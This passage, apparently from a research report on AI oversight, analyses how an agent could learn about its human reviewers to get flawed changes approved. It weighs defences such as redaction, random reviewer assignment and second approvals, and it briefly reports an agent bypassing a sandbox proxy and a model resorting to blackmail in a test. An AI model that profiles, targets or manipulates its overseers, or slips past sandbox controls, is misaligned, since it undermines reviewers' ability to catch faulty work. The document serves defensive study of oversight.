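None of these studies measured how much professional reviewers differ. Companies select and train their reviewers, which may make them more alike. But reviewers also specialise, so one who is excellent at checking payment code may be the weakest on the team at checking network permissions.

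### Learning from each decision

An agent that works with the same people for months may not need a profile at the start. If an agent in the invented team gets a flawed change past a randomly assigned reviewer, there is a 69% chance that that reviewer is the weak one, so the agent learns a lot from one success about whom to try again.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* contains some evidence that repeating a successful approach works. The researchers coded each test email for five persuasion tactics: authority, urgency, money, curiosity and references to the organisation. Having clicked on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by an estimated 4.1 percentage points if the two shared no tactics, and by 11.1 points if they used exactly the same ones. These estimates come from the method that gave the upper end of the paper's range, so the true effects may be smaller.

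The university's staff remained vulnerable despite the training page that followed each click, although some pages worked better than others. When a page discussed emotions or mental shortcuts and also encouraged people to report suspicious emails, the estimated effect of an earlier click fell to almost zero. Reviewers may get much slower feedback than the staff did. An agent receives a reviewer's decision on its change immediately, but the reviewer may not discover a flaw in the change until months later, if ever.

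A long relationship also lets an overseer learn about the agent. A phishing attacker can use a new name for every message, while a coding agent may build a record under one name. If the company traces failures to the changes that caused them, reviewers can become more suspicious of that agent or of a certain kind of change. This could make the reviewers harder to steer over time.

Even if neither side learned in this way, repeated attempts alone would weaken the protection of a second reviewer. At the illustrative rates for two independent approvals, an agent that submitted 50 flawed changes would get at least one accepted about 16% of the time with generic messages and 42% with tailored ones. An agent that learned from its failures could succeed more often.

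The phishing trials can't show how much an agent would gain by learning what each person falls for, because the test emails did not adapt to people's earlier responses. Tóth and colleagues never sent anyone the same message twice, whereas an agent could reuse whatever had worked. The five-day chatbot study did not measure persuasion. A model did learn in training to treat vulnerable users differently, but those users were simulated.

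## Ways of limiting what a model knows about its overseers

Much of what an agent can learn about its reviewers comes from data the company lets it read, so the company can restrict that data. It could remove names from the agent's working material, block access to staff email and the web, keep memories of everyday use out of evaluations, strip rater identities from training data, or assign reviewers at random. These measures make reviewers harder to identify or predict, but they limit the agent's ability to steer reviewers only where that depends on facts about one person. The agent could still write a description that would persuade almost anyone.

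### Removing names from prompts, tickets and logs

A company can replace a reviewer's name with a label everywhere the agent might read it, including logs and tickets (records teams use to track tasks). If her label is always "Reviewer 7", the agent can still study her past decisions and predict the next one without knowing who she is. Using a new label for each task prevents the agent from using the label to link her decisions across tasks, which limits prediction as well as identification.

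Names also appear in technical settings that few people would think to redact. In AISI's sandbox experiment, the agent inferred the operator's full name from a username in its network settings. The researchers later added a proxy, an intermediary meant to hide the institute's internal web addresses. The agent bypassed it, connected directly to outside services and identified the institute from their security certificates.

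Even perfect redaction can't hide who someone is in a small enough group. If a company has only one reviewer for payment changes, any comment on a payment change identifies her, whatever label replaces her name. What she writes may also identify her, as it did for 9 of the 33 scientists in the redacted interviews.

An email address needs the same treatment as a name. Czybik and colleagues started with only the email addresses of the university's staff. They searched for each address, read only the first five results, and found enough public information to tailor emails to more than 3,300 people.

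Redaction causes few problems. Auditors need to know who approved what, but the company can keep the table that links labels to names where the agent cannot read it. The main inconvenience is that the agent no longer knows whom to ask when it has a question, so someone has to set up a channel that forwards questions to the right reviewer.

### Closing off staff mail, chat, directories and web search

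Internal messages contain details about a reviewer that public pages rarely do, such as who her colleagues are and how her team handles a request. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, emails that used a coworker and a shared project were the most tempting. Private messages can also contain secrets, such as the executive's affair in Anthropic's blackmail test. Keeping a model out of mail and chat therefore limits its ability to predict a reviewer, and to steer her in ways that require a secret or a familiar name.

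Web search is less useful for predicting overseers' behavior, since the dossiers that Paleka and colleagues' agent compiled contained little about how people work. Blocking web access would mainly prevent an agent from finding material for threats or contacting a reviewer outside the company's own systems.

Czybik and colleagues recommend reducing the public information that can be linked to an email address, but their results suggest that removing part of it may not be enough. Tailoring added least to the click rate among staff with the longest profiles, which gives no reason to expect that deleting half of a long public record would make someone safer. It doesn't show that the deletion would make them easier to deceive either, because the researchers did not assign profile lengths at random.

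These limits barely hinder a coding agent, which has little use for a reviewer's correspondence. It does need technical documentation, which a company could provide by letting it search only approved sites. The same limits would remove most of the value of an office assistant that answers mail. A company could instead divide the work between two agents, so that the one with access to a manager's mailbox never submits anything for that manager's approval. This fails if the two agents can share information.

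### Keeping memory of everyday use out of evaluations

People who test a chatbot often also use it for their own work. If the product stores past conversations, a safety tester could begin an evaluation with a system that already has months of hers. Testing from a fresh account without stored memory prevents this. It limits how well the system can identify her or predict her behavior at the start of a session, although the system can still learn from what she writes during it.

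Deleting only part of the memory may achieve little. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview transcript, their simulations lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. A few remembered conversations could likewise contain much of what the system would learn from all of them. The separation also fails if the developer trains the next model on the tester's ordinary conversations.

The drawback of testing without memory is that the product may behave differently from the one people use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an earlier conversation made models agree too readily, even when that conversation came from a different user. A company that tested only fresh accounts would miss this effect. The company could instead give the system memories from invented users or consenting volunteers, so that the test includes memory but no information about the tester.

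### Removing rater identities from training data

Developers can remove rater names and account numbers from the training data and keep the ratings. They still need the identities to pay raters and check their work, but the model does not have to see them. Removing them prevents the model from linking a name to a preference, but it could still link a writing style to one. For example, if two raters, Ana and Ben, prefer different kinds of report and write their requests differently, the model could learn to tell from the style of a request which kind of report the rater prefers.

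In that example, a model that cannot tell the raters apart wins approval 60% of the time. Suppose that a cue, such as lower-case typing, points to the right rater with probability $r$. A model that follows the cue wins approval 85% of the time when the cue is right and 35% when it is wrong, so its advantage over ignoring the cue is

$$0.85r+0.35(1-r)-0.6=0.5(r-0.5).$$

Even a cue that is right only 60% of the time adds 5 percentage points, so training would tend to favour using it. The advantage disappears only when the cue's accuracy, $r$, is one half. Removing names lowers $r$ but may leave it well above one half.

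A more reliable method is to have raters judge answers to requests that other people wrote, and to assign those requests at random. The requester's typing habits would then reveal nothing about who will rate the answer. This does not work when people rate their own conversations, as ordinary users do. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users rated their own conversations, and the model learned to single out the vulnerable ones.

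Removing information about staff from the public text used for training is much harder. Filtering out every page with a reviewer's name also removes pages about people with the same name, and misses pages that describe her without naming her. A developer could reasonably filter its own internal documents, where it knows which names to look for. Filtering the whole web for a few hundred employees would probably not be worth it.

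### Assigning reviewers at random

Random assignment prevents the agent from choosing the weakest reviewer, though it doesn't hide anything about them. If the company assigns the reviewer only after the agent has submitted its work, the agent also can't tailor that work to whoever will review it, even if it has an accurate profile of everyone on the team.

The rules for resubmission matter. In the earlier invented team of nine careful reviewers and one weak one, a flawed change has a 5.8% chance with a reviewer picked at random. If the agent can withdraw a rejected change and submit it again to another randomly chosen reviewer, its chance of at least one approval in ten attempts is

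$$1-(1-0.058)^{10}\approx 45\%.$$

That is slightly more than its 40% chance on one attempt with the weak reviewer. Sending every resubmission back to the reviewer who rejected it would reduce the figure to about 26%, even if she forgot each earlier attempt. In practice she would remember them, which would lower the chance further.

A randomly assigned reviewer who has never worked on the payment system may miss flaws that a specialist would catch, so the company would have to choose at random from the few people who know the code. With three specialists, the agent can guess the reviewer correctly a third of the time. It can also avoid having to guess by putting a flaw where none of the three usually looks.

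### What happened when reviewers' names leaked

Scientific reviewers have long been anonymous to the authors whose work they judge, but in November 2025 a software fault removed that protection at ICLR, a large machine learning conference that manages its reviews through a website called OpenReview. *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident* explains that the fault exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, the senior researchers who recommend whether to accept a paper. Somebody collected these details for over 10,000 papers, about 45% of the conference, and circulated them online. After the leak, a commenter also publicly identified the reviewers of 600 papers.

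The organisers soon learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. They also found that outsiders had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. In *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, ICLR adds that reviewers felt pressured to change their scores.

This is good evidence that hiding names had prevented some attempts to influence reviewers. It does not show how many, because the organisers published no count of the reviewers approached before or after the leak. It is also limited evidence about personal profiles, because bribing or threatening someone requires a way to reach them, which a name usually provides.

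The organisers responded with several measures that an AI developer might also use. They froze the discussion, restored every review to its state before the fault appeared, and gave each paper a new area chair so that nobody would know whom to influence. The new area chairs needed a longer deadline and had to estimate where unfinished discussions would have led. Reviewers also lost score changes they had made for good reasons.

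ICLR reports that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years, and takes this as a sign that the response to the leak worked. This comparison is a weak test of whether pressure changed individual decisions. If the leak had caused 100 wrong decisions out of 13,763, those 0.7% would be too few to stand out in an overall trend.

The same fault did far less damage at ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language technology. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) explains that reviewers had finished almost all their reviews before the leak, so only a few late ones could have been unduly influenced. A reviewer's name is therefore most useful to someone trying to influence her before she decides. A company could hide the name until she has decided and reveal it afterwards,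 which would preserve much of the accountability. But an agent that submits changes every day could use the revealed names to build up a record of each reviewer far more easily than an author who submits one paper a year.

Restoring secrecy after a leak is also difficult. OpenReview fixed the fault about an hour after ICLR learned of it, but the data were already circulating, and the last known public copy stayed online until early December. Similarly, if a model has trained on reviewers' names, deleting the training file does not remove what the model has learned.

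### Anonymous juries

American courts sometimes keep jurors' names from the defendant, and even from the lawyers, when a judge believes the jury needs protection from threats or bribes. The usual objection is that the secrecy may lead jurors to conclude the defendant is dangerous. Lawyers also have a harder time finding out whether a juror is biased. Judges try to reduce both problems by giving jurors a neutral reason for the secrecy and by letting lawyers read jurors' questionnaire answers with the names removed.

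The questionnaire shows the difference between identifying a juror and predicting her vote. A lawyer who knows an anonymous juror's job, family situation and opinions of the police can try to predict her vote, but cannot send someone to her house. Anonymity protects jurors mainly from contact outside the courtroom and does little to protect them from arguments tailored to them, which are a normal part of a lawyer's work.

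Comparing the verdicts of anonymous and ordinary juries would not show the effect of anonymity, because judges order it in unusually dangerous cases. Juries have another protection that most AI overseers lack, which is that they usually decide only one case, so nobody can learn to predict them from earlier verdicts.

### France's ban on profiling judges

France tried to stop people from predicting judges' behavior while leaving the judges' names public. Its courts publish their decisions online for free, almost 1.9 million so far according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. A March 2019 law requires the courts to remove the parties' names. Judges' names stay unless publishing them would endanger the safety or privacy of the judge or people close to them.

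The same law made it a crime to reuse these names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how a judge works. McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions* gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. It adds that France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, noting concerns that people could use such analyses to choose favourable courts and judges. An AI agent that sends its work to a lenient reviewer would be doing the same thing.

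Critics thought the ban far too broad. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) argues that it outlaws effectively all analysis of individual judges, including traditional legal scholarship. According to the article, one trigger for the ban was a study that used machine learning to compare judges in asylum cases and found large differences between them. A public that cares about fair trials would want to know about such differences. Similarly, a company would want to know if one of its reviewers approved 40% of flawed changes, so that it could train her or move her to other work.

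The ban does not seem to have solved the problem. The justice minister asked a working group to review the system, and in *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (Ludet, 2025) the group recommended almost unanimously that courts remove the names of judges and clerks from decisions before publication. According to the Assemblée nationale's summary, the group found the ban insufficient to prevent profiling. It based this conclusion on discussions and hearings with the people affected, not on a measurement of profiling before and after 2019.

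The justice ministry told the Assemblée nationale that removing judges' names would limit profiling, but that digital tools might still identify judges in small courts, where a single judge often handles one type of case. It therefore wanted to keep the criminal penalty as well. Ludet's working group also noticed that people could request copies of individual decisions under looser rules, and recommended closing that route.

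In 2026, a government bill proposed removing judges' names, and members of parliament from several parties objected. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N° 26*, argued that citizens need the names to understand how the courts work, and warned that rich private companies could rebuild the data while independent researchers lost access. Coulomme, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N° 340*, cited the right in the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man to hold every public official to account, and added that people can often find out judges' names anyway. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 387* similarly argues that judges rule in the name of the French people.

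The Assemblée nationale adopted the first two of these amendments, both of which deleted the proposal. Parliament later passed a law on criminal justice, dated 23 July 2026. Ministère de la Justice's *Entrée en vigueur des dispositions pénales de la loi n° 2026-651* (2026) does not list the removal of names, but it covers only the law's criminal provisions, so it does not show what happened to the proposal.

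The accountability objection is much weaker for AI oversight. Hiding a judge's name from the public keeps it from the people in whose name she rules, but a reviewer whose name is hidden from a coding agent is still fully accountable to her employer, and to a regulator if one asks. Ludet's working group proposed a similar division for France, with redacted decisions for the general public and fuller versions for professional and research users who sign a usage agreement.

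The warning about unequal access applies better here. A capable model is the party most likely to reconstruct what was redacted, while the staff who check its work may find redacted records harder to use. A company that redacts its review history should therefore keep the full version for the people who investigate failures.

France's experience is also a reason for caution about simply telling a model not to use personal information. Like the French ban, such an instruction forbids using the data but leaves them within reach. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, took the same approach to the OpenReview leak, warning in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* that it will treat any use of the leaked identities as a serious violation. In Anthropic's test, explicit instructions made blackmail much rarer but did not stop it. A ban is also harder to enforce on a model, because a company that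 sells rankings of judges has to show them to its customers, while a model may fit its answer to the reader without recording this even in its reasoning.

### What data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, so it protects the code reviewers and safety testers of an EU-based developer as well as its customers. Records labeled "Reviewer 7" are still personal data if the company can look up who that reviewer is.

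Two of its principles support access limits. Data minimisation means that a company may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Purpose limitation means that data collected for one purpose, such as running a mail system, cannot simply be reused for an incompatible one. A company would struggle to explain why a coding agent needs its reviewer's private messages. It could more easily justify giving them to an office assistant, because necessity depends on the purpose, and "help with office work" is a broad one.

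The GDPR also defines profiling, which the glossary in Ludet's report summarises as processing personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life. The regulation itself mentions performance at work, reliability and behaviour. An overseer profile that a company deliberately compiled would clearly qualify. The GDPR allows profiling, but the company needs a legal basis and must tell the people concerned. The stricter rule on automated decisions would seldom help a reviewer, because it covers decisions that a machine makes about someone, such as refusing a loan. An agent that exploits a profile is trying to influence a decision the reviewer makes herself.

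The definition applies less clearly when nobody asked for a profile and the agent merely worked out from past reviews that a reviewer never opens configuration files. The French ban is stricter on this point because it covers any reuse of judges' names that has the purpose or effect of predicting their work, so an unintended profile would also count. A company could borrow this wording for its policy on agents and prohibit any data access that has the effect of making individual reviewers predictable.

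Legal protection also depends on where overseers work. The GDPR will often not apply to an American developer's staff in California, although California's own privacy law has covered employees of larger companies since 2023 and also limits the use of personal data to what is reasonably necessary. Raters hired by a contractor in another country may have different rights. These laws are also meant to protect people from misuse of their data, not to keep human approval of an AI system's actions meaningful. If a reviewer willingly let the agent read all her messages, her consent would not make her decisions any harder to predict.

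### Objections to limiting access

Redacting tickets doesn't remove what a model learned about well-known overseers in training, which may include years of a prominent engineer's blog posts. But this knowledge is useful only if the model knows that she is the reviewer, so hiding who will review its work protects her too. Her public writing may also be a poor guide to her decisions, since even hundreds of survey answers barely improved predictions in Peng and colleagues' tests. For the most sensitive evaluations, a developer could also include testers who have published little.

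Writing style can identify a reviewer even when comments are unsigned. A company could have reviewers choose from fixed options, such as "needs a test" or "unclear purpose", or have another model rewrite their comments in neutral language. Both would make feedback less precise, and the rewriting model can introduce mistakes. Rewriting also leaves the content intact, so if only one reviewer ever asks about error handling, a neutrally worded question about it still identifies her.

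An AI assistant needs to know some things about the people it works with. It has to know who is at work to schedule a review, and it should know whether the reader is an engineer or a lawyer when it explains a change. A person's role and availability are usually enough, for example "a payments specialist, free until five". The assistant does not need to know that the specialist approves almost everything on Friday afternoons. Limiting what it knows would prevent some useful adaptation, such as keeping summaries short for a reviewer who prefers them, but the reviewer could state that preference in a setting she controls.

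A harder problem is that removing details from an environment can make a model suspect it is being tested. AISI raises this concern about its own sandbox, where the agent concluded it was being evaluated partly from the nature of its deployment. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, redaction would make the results overstate how well it normally behaves.

Filling the gaps with invented names and messages would make the environment look more natural, but invented details can lead an agent to real people, as they did in AISI's later cyber test. It may be better to apply the same limits in ordinary work. If coding agents never see reviewers' names, they can't use missing names to tell a test from ordinary work. This won't help with personal assistants and other systems that normally know their users well. Tests of those systems need invented details, and someone has to check that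 the names don't belong to real people.

The last objection is that persuasion works without personal data, as the large British trial showed. Access limits are therefore a poor defence against a persuasive agent. They are more useful against an agent that predicts what its reviewer won't check, because it needs information about her to know which files she skips. The agent may still guess that she skims configuration files because most reviewers do, so the limits remove only the advantage it gets from knowing about her in particular.

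### Comparison with second approvals and independent checks

If we use the rates from the German phishing trial as an illustration, removing the profile reduces an agent's chance of getting past a single reviewer by less than half, while adding an independent second reviewer reduces its chance of getting past review about tenfold. Removing the profile can also be less effective than a check that doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work, such as running tests that another team wrote or comparing the agent's report with the system's logs.

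Suppose such a check catches a share $c$ of flawed changes before a reviewer sees them. With the profile in place, the agent succeeds $(1-c)\times 10.4\%$ of the time. Removing the profile instead leaves it with 5.9%, so the check is better if

$$(1-c)\times 10.4\% < 5.9\%,$$

which is true when it catches more than about 43% of the flaws. An automatic test does not become tired or respond to a friendly tone. The agent could still learn what the test misses, however, so a company should withhold the details of the tests along with the details of the reviewers.

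Second approvals take a lot of reviewers' time because every change needs one. If an agent submits 200 changes a week and each takes 20 minutes to review, a second reviewer adds about 67 hours of work a week. Redacting the review history takes some work to set up and little afterwards. It makes sense to limit access to the history for all changes, and to require two approvals only for changes that could do serious harm, such as a change to the payment system.

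The measures also strengthen each other. Two reviewers give less protection if the agent knows both of them and can find a flaw that neither will notice. Hiding who they are until the agent has submitted its work makes such a flaw harder to find. It also keeps the agent from telling the second reviewer that the first has already agreed, provided neither reviewer can see the other's decision.

### Which data to withhold first

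The table ranks types of data by how much protection a company could expect from withholding them, weighed against the drawbacks of doing so. The ranking is a judgement based mostly on evidence from phishing, surveys and simulated users. Experiments with real reviewers could change it.

| Data to withhold | What becomes harder for the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Who will review a change, until after submission | Choosing a lenient reviewer or writing for a particular one | Very low |
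| Records of the flaws each reviewer missed | Predicting what she will overlook | Very low |
| Rater identities in training data | Learning one rater's preferences | Low |
| Testers' own conversations with the model | Recognising and predicting a tester | Low, if tests use other people's memories |
| Overseers' private messages | Making threats or inventing a convincing pretext | Low for coding agents, high for office assistants |
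| Past decisions linked to one reviewer | Predicting her next decision | Moderate |
| General web search | Researching a reviewer's life | High for many tasks |

Reviewer assignments are the easiest information to withhold because the agent can do its work without them. Records of missed flaws are almost as easy to withhold. They are usually in the reports a company writes after a failure, which may name the person who approved the change. An agent may need to know what went wrong to avoid repeating the mistake, but it doesn't need to know who overlooked it.

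Past decisions are probably the best predictor of what a reviewer will do, but they come lower in the table because agents have a good reason to read them, which is to learn the team's standards from examples. A company can keep most of this benefit by removing the reviewers' names and mixing all the reviews together, or by turning the reviews into written guidelines. The agent would then learn that the team rejects payment changes without a second reviewer, but not which members sometimes forget to ask for one.

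The table does not include names because removing them achieves little on its own. But withholding assignments and past decisions also requires removing names, since a reviewer's name on an old comment is enough to link it to all her others.
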